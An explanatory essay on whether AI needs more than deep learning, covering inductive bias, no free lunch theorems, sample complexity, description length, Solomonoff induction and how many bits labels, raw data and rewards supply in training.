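# Does AI need more than deep learning? Inductive bias, information theory and the case for learning from data

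## What it means to learn from data, and what an inductive bias is

Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks by adjusting their weights, step by step, to reduce error on data. Today's leading language models and image classifiers use it. Researchers have argued for decades about whether a network with sufficient data and computation can learn everything that intelligence requires, or whether people must supply some of the knowledge or structure. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, describes two well-known positions. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that scale with computation have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on structure encoded by hand. Researchers in the neurosymbolic programme, which the review traces back at least to the cognitive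 scientist Gary Marcus, respond to a network's failures by adding an explicit structural component to it.

People who say that AI needs "more than deep learning" may want to *replace* it with another method or *supplement* it with structure, search, symbols or new objectives. For example, connecting a language model that writes mathematical proofs to a proof checker, an ordinary program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules of logic, supplements deep learning, because the network's weights still come from the same training. Discarding the network and its training, and having a program search for logical rules that reproduce known examples, replaces it. Evidence for one claim can weaken the other. If the model can prove a theorem only with the checker's help, that supports adding to the network rather than discarding it.

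Neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols, rules, programs or proof checkers, are mostly supplements in this sense. A world model (a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action) is also a supplement if it is a deep network. The boundary is not always sharp. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that uses gradient methods to search for a logical program, then extracts that program to do the reasoning. This keeps deep learning's style of training but takes the final answers from rules.

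### Networks and their training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a photograph, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple curve, called the activation function. The results are the input to the next layer, and the last layer's results are the network's output, such as the probabilities of "cat" and "dog".

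Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction, a loss function measures how wrong it is, and an optimizer changes the weights to make the next prediction a little better. Gradient descent, the standard family of optimizers, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers it. For example, if there is one weight w, the loss is (w − 3)² and the step size is 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and on towards 3. This loss has only one low point, but a deep network's loss has many, so the starting weights and the path the optimizer takes affect where training ends.

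People can label the data with answers, such as the word "cat" for a photograph. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts one part of unlabelled data from another, such as the next word of a text. Pretraining is a first, general stage of training on a very large corpus, before training for particular tasks. For language models, it is mostly self-supervised. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of the game and its own practice, without human games to copy.

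### Why 1, 2, 4 has no single continuation

Most people who see 1, 2, 4 expect 8, because each number is double the last. But the formula (n² + n + 2)/2 also gives 1, 2 and 4 when n is 0, 1 and 2, as *Mathematical recreations* works out, and its next value is 7. Adding the term c·n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 to the formula, which is zero at all three known points, changes the fourth number to 7 + c, where c can be any number.

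More data would eliminate some of these rules but not others. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its interior into regions. The largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. The sequence's entry in OEIS, the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, includes a warning against inferring powers of two from the first five terms.

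A learner that predicts anything beyond its examples needs some basis for its choice other than those examples. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The word "bias" is not a criticism here. The no free lunch theorem shows that no bias beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. In deep learning, the bias is largely implicit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that nobody explicitly designed the learning algorithm to have it, so researchers must find out what it is after the fact.

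A *prior* is an inductive bias written as a probability for each possible rule before any data arrive. Suppose a learner gives doubling a prior of 0.6 and the quadratic formula 0.1. Both rules predict 1, 2, 4 with certainty, so seeing those numbers leaves the odds at six to one. A fourth term of 8 would rule out the quadratic, but not the rule that counts regions in a circle. Whether the preference for doubling helps depends on where the numbers came from. If they count regions in a circle, it leads to wrong predictions from the sixth term on. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the same point about network designs, whose advantages depend on the data and the task.

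Giving a rule a prior of zero is a hard bias, because no amount of evidence can then raise its probability. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues for soft biases, which favour some rules over others without excluding any. Its running example is a polynomial with terms up to a high power of x and a penalty that grows with the power. If the points lie on a line, the fit is a line, and the higher terms are used only when the data can't be fitted well without them. In tests on three curves, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training set size. The penalty creates a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to prefer rules with short descriptions.

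### Where a bias can sit

In a small experiment reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes perfectly, so the network could have used any of them to fit the training data. It used location, whereas people classify by shape, and it did no better than random guessing once the objects were moved. A different architecture would have prevented that, and architecture is only one of at least six places where a designer can introduce a bias, knowingly or not.

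Architecture is one source of inductive bias. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so shifting the image shifts the network's response to match, at least approximately. This is called translation *equivariance*. In general, an equivariant network is built so that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. Much smaller architectural changes matter too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned only a language model's activation functions, 128 numbers in all, to a dataset. They then froze these functions and trained new models from scratch. This improved results on all seven datasets they tried, but functions tuned on mathematics did worse than standard ones on ordinary language. The models were small, with 40 to 120 million weights, and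 it is not yet known whether the gains persist in large ones.

The objective, or loss function, determines which errors count. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, even if the images contain other useful information.

**Optimizer.** Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with an optimizer named Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks than networks trained with two common alternatives. They also stored what they had learned in fewer dimensions, even when the networks started out identical. This is a toy case, which the paper compares to a thought experiment, but it shows that an optimizer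 affects more than how fast a network learns.

**Initialization.** A network's starting weights need not be random. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a network learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. That is a two-hundredfold difference in *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The better weights came from training on many related tasks, which itself required data. In the paper's own test of learning a concept from five pictures, the gap between the best and worst of four architectures shrank from about eight percentage points to under four when each started with weights trained this way. All four still failed on tasks far from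 those they had trained on.

**Choice of data.** Adding rotated copies of each photograph to the training data trains a network to ignore orientation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts this as an inductive bias because someone must know which changes leave the correct answer the same. An engineer could build the same assumption into the architecture instead, so a network with a simple architecture may still depend heavily on its designer's assumptions.

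A model can acquire an inductive bias from an earlier stage of training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained a language model of a billion weights on artificial formal languages. It then reached the same loss on natural language with 33% fewer training tokens, the words and word fragments that such models read. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model first on logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of English. It reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer English tokens than a model without the logic, and finished at 87.4%, against 77.3% for the other model. However, next-word prediction itself improved by only about 1%, and the set included only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%, which may make the method look better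 than it is.

### Counting in bits

Both sides of the dispute state their arguments in bits. A *bit* is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning which of eight equally likely doors hides a prize gives you three bits, because halving eight doors three times leaves one. In general, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome carries more information than a common one.

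*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome drawn from a known distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads one time in five, the entropy is 0.2 × log₂(5) + 0.8 × log₂(1.25), or about 0.72 bits. A good code can therefore record 10,000 tosses of that coin in roughly 7,200 bits.

Unlike entropy, which describes a source of data, *Kolmogorov complexity* describes a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001, and a program of 43 characters (344 bits at 8 bits a character) prints it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The choice of programming language changes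 these lengths by at most a constant. A larger difficulty is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. In practice, people use a file compressor, and the length of its output gives an upper limit.

A more workable quantity is the two-part *description length*, which is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data with that model's help. Grünwald writes it as L(H) + L(D|H), for a hypothesis H and data D, and the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum. Consider 10,000 digits of which 2,000 are ones, in no evident order. Stating the number of ones takes 14 bits, and the digits then take about 7,219, for a total of 7,233, compared with 10,000 for writing them out. The same kind of model takes about 8,127 bits in total for the repeating string,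 which has 2,500 ones. The 43-character program takes 344 bits and reproduces that string exactly, so the data need no further bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the L(H) term as a complexity penalty, because a model that takes more bits to state must save correspondingly more on the data.

This way of choosing between rules still relies on assumptions, because someone has to decide how many bits to assign each hypothesis. Grünwald grants that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. A code that uses three bits for a rule in effect gives that rule a prior probability of one in eight, so the choice of code is itself an inductive bias.

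### Presence, extraction and cost

"Deep learning cannot learn this from data" can be a claim about the data, the algorithm or the resources required, and people in the dispute often don't distinguish between them.

The data may not contain the information needed to identify the intended rule. Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons showed that the rule was shape, and more pictures of the same kind would not have helped. The learner needed either different pictures or a bias towards shape.

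Sometimes the data contain the needed information, given modest assumptions, but a particular algorithm fails to extract it. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on exact samples of the curve x². Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 150 cut the error within the sampled range from 0.399 to 0.052. Beyond that range, a network of this type continues in a straight line while the true curve bends away. An algorithm that considers only quadratics recovers the whole curve from any three of the points, because its bias happens to be right for this curve, but it would be useless on most others.

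Learning takes examples and computation, and the amounts needed can rise steeply with the number of inputs. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner provably needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. Rocha and colleagues count the straight pieces a network needs to approximate smooth curved functions. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many pieces with one input and a million times as many with six, and the network needs examples to place them. Targets with helpful structure can take far fewer examples and far less computation to learn, which is why the right bias is so valuable.

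A learner with plenty of data can still fail because it lacks computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed of, say, 128 bits into a million bits that look like coin tosses. The output contains at most 128 bits of entropy, and a learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find one that matches the output so far, and predict the rest. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no learner with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity*, which is the amount of structure, in bits, that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The epiplexity of the generator's output is close to zero.

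## Proofs that no learner can do without assumptions, 1964–1997

A learner with no inductive bias, which chooses between rules using only its data, can conclude nothing about cases outside that data, as Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980).

Suppose ten on-off switches control a lamp, and a learner must work out which of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings light it. A rule assigns "lit" or "dark" to every setting, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. The learner tries 900 settings and discards every rule that doesn't match the results. The remaining rules agree on those 900 settings but include every possible combination of "lit" and "dark" for the other 124, so there are 2¹²⁴ of them, or about 2 × 10³⁷.

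The learner must now predict the result at a new setting. For each surviving rule that gives "lit" there, another gives "dark" and is otherwise identical. So exactly 2¹²³ rules give each answer, and the same tie occurs at all 124 unseen settings. More data would not break the tie. Even after 1,023 settings, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the last one. Specifying a rule takes 1,024 bits, and each observation supplies one bit, which applies only to its own setting.

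### Sixteen bits instead of 1,024

If the learner considers only "and" rules, such as "the lamp lights when switch 2 is on and switch 7 is off", a rule can require each switch to be on, require it to be off or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, and picking one takes about 16 bits. Each observation now carries information about other settings too. The first setting that lights the lamp eliminates every rule that requires any switch to be in the opposite position, leaving 1,024 rules. If a second setting that lights the lamp differs from the first in five switches, the true rule must ignore those five, leaving 32 rules.

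How many examples does such a learner need? Let |H| be the number of rules it considers, ε the error rate it should not exceed, and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it anyway. Course notes from Princeton University give a sufficient number of random examples, m, for any learner that finds a rule in H consistent with all of them:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof starts with a single rule whose error rate is above ε. The rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

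For the "and" rules, ln 59,049 is about 11, and for 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. To reach an error rate of 10%, the learner therefore needs about (11 + 3)/0.1 = 140 examples. This holds however often each setting comes up, as long as the test settings come from the same distribution as the examples and some "and" rule describes the lamp.

By this formula, at 10% error, each extra bit needed to pick out a rule adds about seven examples, so a restriction can be useful without being narrow. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) suggest allowing every predictor that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. About seven billion examples would be enough for that class, which is not specific to lamps or any other subject. For all 2¹⁰²⁴ lamp rules, the formula gives about 7,130 examples, although there are only 1,024 settings.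 If the settings are equally likely, a learner with that many examples has seen nearly all of them and can memorise the answers.

The same counting supports a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. There are few short rules, so a short rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Notes from the University at Buffalo trace this result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

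A restriction can also exclude the correct rule. Suppose the lamp lights when exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is on. No "and" rule describes this, and if all settings are equally likely, even the best one is wrong a quarter of the time. More examples can't reduce that error.

### The bias-variance argument of 1992

Statisticians can measure this trade-off by splitting a learner's expected squared error into three parts, as in course notes from the University of Washington. The first is noise in the data, which no learner can remove. The second is bias, which here means the gap between the truth and the learner's average prediction over many possible training sets. The third is variance, the amount by which predictions change from one training set to another. Strong assumptions usually reduce variance, but they increase bias if they are wrong.

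For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 3, and each measurement of it has a noise variance of 4. One learner ignores the data and always answers 2, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. Another averages n measurements, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4/n. With one measurement, the first learner's expected squared error is 1 and the averaging learner's is 4. Their errors are equal at four measurements, and at a hundred the averaging learner's error is 0.04. So a slightly wrong assumption reduces error when data are scarce but increases it when they are plentiful.

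Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat applied this reasoning to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). A flexible network has low bias, but they argued that on hard problems of perception it would need impractically many examples to reduce its variance. They concluded that designers must build in the important properties and tune them through experience. They considered the main challenge to be how to represent a problem rather than how to learn. They supported this with experiments on handwritten digits, and judged the networks of the day largely inadequate for difficult perception.

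This was an early and careful case for built-in structure, but its conclusion depends on an estimate of how much data is impractical. The decomposition itself implies only that variance falls as data increase. Networks trained on far larger datasets have since become the leading image classifiers. This is evidence against the pessimism of 1992, but less so against the advice to build in structure, because many of those networks are convolutional and so have some of the recommended structure.

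### Wolpert's theorem

Mitchell's tie arises when a learner gives every surviving rule an equal vote. David Wolpert proved a similar result for all learners, including those that strongly favor some rules over others, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). Suppose each case has one of two labels, a prediction is either right or wrong, and every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one. Then every learner has an expected error of one half on unseen cases. This is the best-known of the no free lunch theorems.

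The proof for the lamp starts with a fixed set of settings that the learner observes and any other setting, x. Each possible rule can be paired with the rule that differs from it only at x. Both rules in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction at x whichever rule is true. That prediction is right for one rule and wrong for the other, so the average error at x is one half. The same argument works for every unseen setting and every training set.

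*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last.

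The theorem has an odd consequence for cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners that holds back part of the data and selects the learner that predicts it best. Under Wolpert's assumptions, selecting the learner that predicts the held-back data worst works equally well. However, the result depends on how one measures error, and Wolpert (1995) notes that some learners do have an advantage under squared error. For example, if the labels are 0 and 1, a learner that always answers ½ has a squared error of ¼, whereas one that always answers 0 or 1 averages ½.

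Wolpert's theorem is also consistent with the guarantee that 140 examples are enough for "and" rules. The guarantee limits how often a bad rule will fit the examples. If all 2¹⁰²⁴ lamp rules are equally likely, as Wolpert assumed, the chance that any "and" rule fits 140 different settings is less than one in 10³⁷, so the limit still holds.

Most criticism has focused on the assumption that all rules are equally likely. That assumption makes each label an independent coin toss, so 900 labels contain no information about the next one. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes a universe where learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that as many distributions over rules favour one learner as favour its rival, so anyone who prefers a learner must show that the real distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only applies the same equal weighting to distributions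 instead of rules, and that Wolpert, who introduced the assumption, has to justify it.

This objection seems right, but it doesn't refute Wolpert's weaker claim that pure reasoning can't establish which learners are better. He never held that all learners are equally good in practice. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, applies the point to back-propagation, the procedure that computes how each weight in a neural network affects the loss. Anyone who uses back-propagation to make predictions about the real world is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

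### A version without the average

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook has a different no free lunch theorem, which does not assume that all rules are equally likely. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof of it. The theorem applies to any learner that sees fewer than half of the possible cases. For every such learner, there is a true rule and a distribution of cases for which it has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate above one eighth. A learner that always outputs that rule would make no errors.

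The proof uses the same pairing as Wolpert's. The learner sees m examples drawn from 2m equally likely cases, so at least m cases remain unseen. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen cases, and therefore on at least a quarter of all 2m. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, so its expected error is at least ¼. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the rate for that labelling must be above ⅛ with probability at least 1/7.

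For the lamp, this means that no learner with 511 examples or fewer is safe against every rule, though some learners may still be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Gordon Belot has shown that, in some prediction problems, for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same situations and more, so none is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer to conclude, more modestly than Wolpert, that no learner working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other learner would.

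### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff had already proposed a very general prior in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). It included every rule that a computer can follow and gave more weight to those with short programs. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains the modern form, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970.

A universal computer can run any program. The prior probability of a sequence of bits is the chance that such a computer's output begins with that sequence when fair coin tosses determine its program. A program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), so a sequence with a short program gets a relatively high prior. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the priors of the two possible continuations. In effect, all programs make predictions, and each gains or loses weight according to how well it has predicted so far.

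Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits when it gives probability p to what happens. If a program starts with weight w, Solomonoff's predictor never loses more than log₂(1/w) bits beyond what that program loses, on any sequence of any length. The predictor's probability for the sequence is a sum over all programs, so it is at least w times the probability that this program gives the sequence. For the string that repeats 0001, Grünwald's program was 344 bits long. If its weight is 2^(−344), Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 344 bits in total, even if the string goes on forever, whereas someone who guesses at random loses one bit on every digit. If any computable process generates the data, including one with random elements, the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1.

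No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the essential argument in 1963. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (or either, if they are equal). A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor loses at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. So no computable predictor can learn all computable patterns. A computer can calculate better and better approximations to Solomonoff's predictions, but it cannot, in general, determine how close they are.

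The prior also depends on the programming language. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the effect is limited to a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a one-symbol command for doubling, 1, 2, 4 continues most simply with 8. In a language with a command for counting the regions of a circle, the doubling rule could be thousands of bits longer than the region-counting rule. Enough data would correct a bad choice of language, but with only a few dozen bits of data, the learner's answer depends mostly on the language.

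Supporters of Solomonoff's method treat it as an ideal that practical learners should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this advice is nearly empty, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation given a suitable choice of language and limits on computation. Every approximation that a computer can run also loses the universal guarantee, so it has restrictive assumptions like any other learner. If the advice is only to consider as many hypotheses as possible, Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" It would be more useful to find out which biases a learner has and where they are appropriate.

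Sterkenburg is right that a computable learner can't be universal, but being "restrictive" in this sense may matter very little in practice. Putnam's proof constructs a sequence by running the predictor and contradicting each prediction, and there is no reason to expect real-world data to arise that way. A learner could fail on such sequences and still succeed on every problem anyone cares about. The proof doesn't show whether the learner's other failures would matter more.

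### What kind of bias the theorems require

The theorems establish that a learner needs some bias to predict unseen cases better than chance across a set of problems, but not that the bias must be specific to a domain. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) write in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that people often cite these theorems to justify biases tailored to particular problems. But under Wolpert's average, a network designed for images has an error of one half on unseen cases, the same as a generic one. Favouring either network requires a further premise about which problems occur in the world, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are compressible and share much of their structure.

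The theorems also do not show that anyone must design the bias by hand. Ben-David (2024) gives the example of rats that fall ill after eating. Because of a bias that evolved, they connect the illness with the taste and smell of the food, not with a noise they heard during the meal. A neural network can likewise acquire useful biases from earlier training, as the models trained first on formal languages or logic did.

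The theorems still apply when a learner acquires its bias from data. The earlier and later stages of training can be treated as one learner that takes in the data from both, and that learner must have begun with some bias in its architecture, optimizer or starting weights. Otherwise it could not have carried anything over from the first stage to the second. But its initial bias can be much more general than the one it ends up with.

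## Counting the bits in labels, raw data and rewards, 2010–2026

A learner must get the bits that pick out a rule from either its starting bias or its data. In lectures around 2010, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that labelled examples can't be the brain's main source of these bits. The brain has to set about 10¹⁴ connection weights in about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. If each weight takes one bit, setting them all requires 10¹⁴/10⁹ = 10⁵ bits per second.

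Labels fall far short of this. Suppose someone names an object for a child once a second, day and night, choosing from 1,000 equally likely words. Each name carries about 10 bits, one ten-thousandth of the requirement. Hinton proposed keeping gradient training but having the network learn the probability of an image rather than the probability of a label given the image, because only the senses supply anything like 10⁵ bits a second.

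Hinton and Peter Dayan had given the underlying reason in a 1996 paper, *Varieties of Helmholtz Machines*. They argued in terms of description length, where the weights must save more bits in describing the data than it takes to describe the weights themselves. In supervised learning the data are the labels, so each example can justify at most as many bits of weights as there are predictable bits in its label. In unsupervised learning the data are the inputs, and the limit is their redundancy, which is usually far greater. The paper also warns that the extra information may have nothing to do with the labels, a caveat that recurs throughout this debate.

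### Does every weight need its own bit?

The figure of 10⁵ bits a second is very rough. In a 2016 lecture, *Leçon Inaugurale au Collège de France*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, put the number of connections at 10¹⁵, which would raise the requirement tenfold. One bit per weight is also a guess. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small language model on random sequences of tokens, which it could compress only by memorizing them. It stored about four bits per weight. But that is how much a weight can hold, and a network may work well with much less.

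For example, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), which Hinton co-wrote, describes a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Each label carried at most about 10 bits, so together they supplied at most about 13 million bits, or about a fifth of a bit per weight. The paper reports that this was too little to prevent overfitting by itself, and describes the extra measures used against it. Even so, the network clearly beat the previous best results.

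It could do so because its weights were not independent. In his slides, Hinton made an exception for highly redundant weights, and the shared filters of a convolutional network are an example. Even separate weights need not each have one correct value, because many settings give nearly the same outputs. A soft bias can select among these settings, as it did for Wilson's 15th-order polynomial. A brain also inherits some of its wiring. The genome is far too small to list 10¹⁴ values, but it could encode rules that set many of them at once.

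So the argument does not show that a brain needs 10⁵ bits a second. Its comparison between sources is better supported, because raw input contains many more predictable bits than labels do.

### LeCun's cake

LeCun turned that comparison into a ranking at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016. If intelligence is a cake, he said, most of it is unsupervised learning, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. His slides, *Deep Learning*, give figures for each. In reinforcement learning, the machine predicts an occasional reward, which provides "a few bits for some samples". Human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Predicting part of the input from the rest, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions. LeCun later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised", as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) reports.

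Researchers in reinforcement learning objected that rewards need not be so rare. DeepMind researchers answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley presented a method that treats whatever happened as if it had been the goal. When a robot arm misses its target, the attempt is still a useful example of how to reach the place where the arm ended up.

The success of pretrained language models supported LeCun's ranking. Most of the information in these models now comes from self-supervised prediction of text, and developers add smaller amounts of supervised and reinforcement learning afterwards. Hinton and LeCun had asked for a new objective within deep learning, and this one worked so well that people no longer think of it as an addition.

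However, the number of bits was a poor guide to which data would work first. Late in training, a language model gets about three bits of new information from each token of text, or about 3,000 bits from a 1,000-token passage. That is within the range LeCun gave for human labels and far below the millions for video. Yet text produced the breakthrough, while LeCun acknowledged in 2019 that self-supervised learning still did not work very well for predicting video. Many of the bits in a video frame encode details that no model could predict or that matter little for anything else.

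### The same count applied to rewards

By 2025, leading developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. A model writes a long chain of reasoning, and a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that this method provides very little information for the computation it uses.

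A pass-or-fail reward can't carry more bits, on average, than its own entropy. If the model passes with probability p, that is:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

A pass-or-fail reward carries 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. In Patel's example, an untrained model guesses the next word at random from 100,000 tokens. Each guess yields about 0.0002 bits, whereas seeing the correct token yields nearly 17. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports 60 small training runs that fit this pattern, in which the task was to memorise a random number. The theory predicts that a learner shown the number needs the same few episodes whatever the size of the range, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of episodes proportional to the size of the range.

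Readers showed that Patel's charts appeared to favour rewards at pass rates above 50% only because they compared an average with a single outcome. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers. Seeing the correct answer yields 1.49 bits on average, while finding out whether a sampled guess was correct yields 0.91. These amounts are equal only if there are two possible answers, since ruling one out then reveals the other.

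*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information per token in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining offers at most 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run. As a check, Ord estimated that GPT-4 had about 3 × 10¹³ bits of weights and 10¹³ tokens of training data, which is also 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed at a million tokens per attempt, which makes the figure a hundred times smaller.

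Ord also checked benchmark results for signs of inefficiency. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

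### Why one number limits the update

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman sketched a short proof of the limit of about one bit per attempt. It applies to policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. After each attempt, these methods calculate the change in the weights by multiplying the direction that would make the attempt more likely by a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than others on the same problem. The direction does not depend on the reward, so all the information in the update about what earns rewards must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂B bits, however large the model and however long the attempt.

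The totals are surprisingly small. Schulman's team trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts in training, which comes to less than a megabyte at one bit each.

If rewards supply so few bits, a small *adapter* (a set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged) should be able to store them all. Schulman's team tested this and found that training adapters with 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own weights.

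Other methods can get more information from each attempt. Schulman notes that this limit does not apply to a system that also learns to predict what it will observe, and so builds a world model. AlphaZero avoided the limit by training its network to match the move probabilities that its search produced at every position, so each game provided far more information than the result alone.

### Few bits, but about the task

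Despite these small totals, models trained with rewards have improved quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that clear gains can appear in as few as ten training steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so ten steps would provide at most 5,120 bits. The essay speculates that this is enough because nearly all of those bits concern success at the task, while most pretraining bits concern details such as exact wording, which are noise for someone who only wants correct answers. Patel and Ord had both conceded that reward bits may be worth more than other bits.

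In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little a model needs to store to improve at mathematics. They trained only 13 numbers and used random matrices, which stayed fixed, to turn them into changes across a network of 7.6 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. The model received about 90,000 rewards, so it needed only a tiny fraction of the bits they could have carried. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with the same 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

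Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards separate useful information from noise. Over many attempts, features that help an answer succeed correlate with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a supervised learner has to store the wording along with the method.

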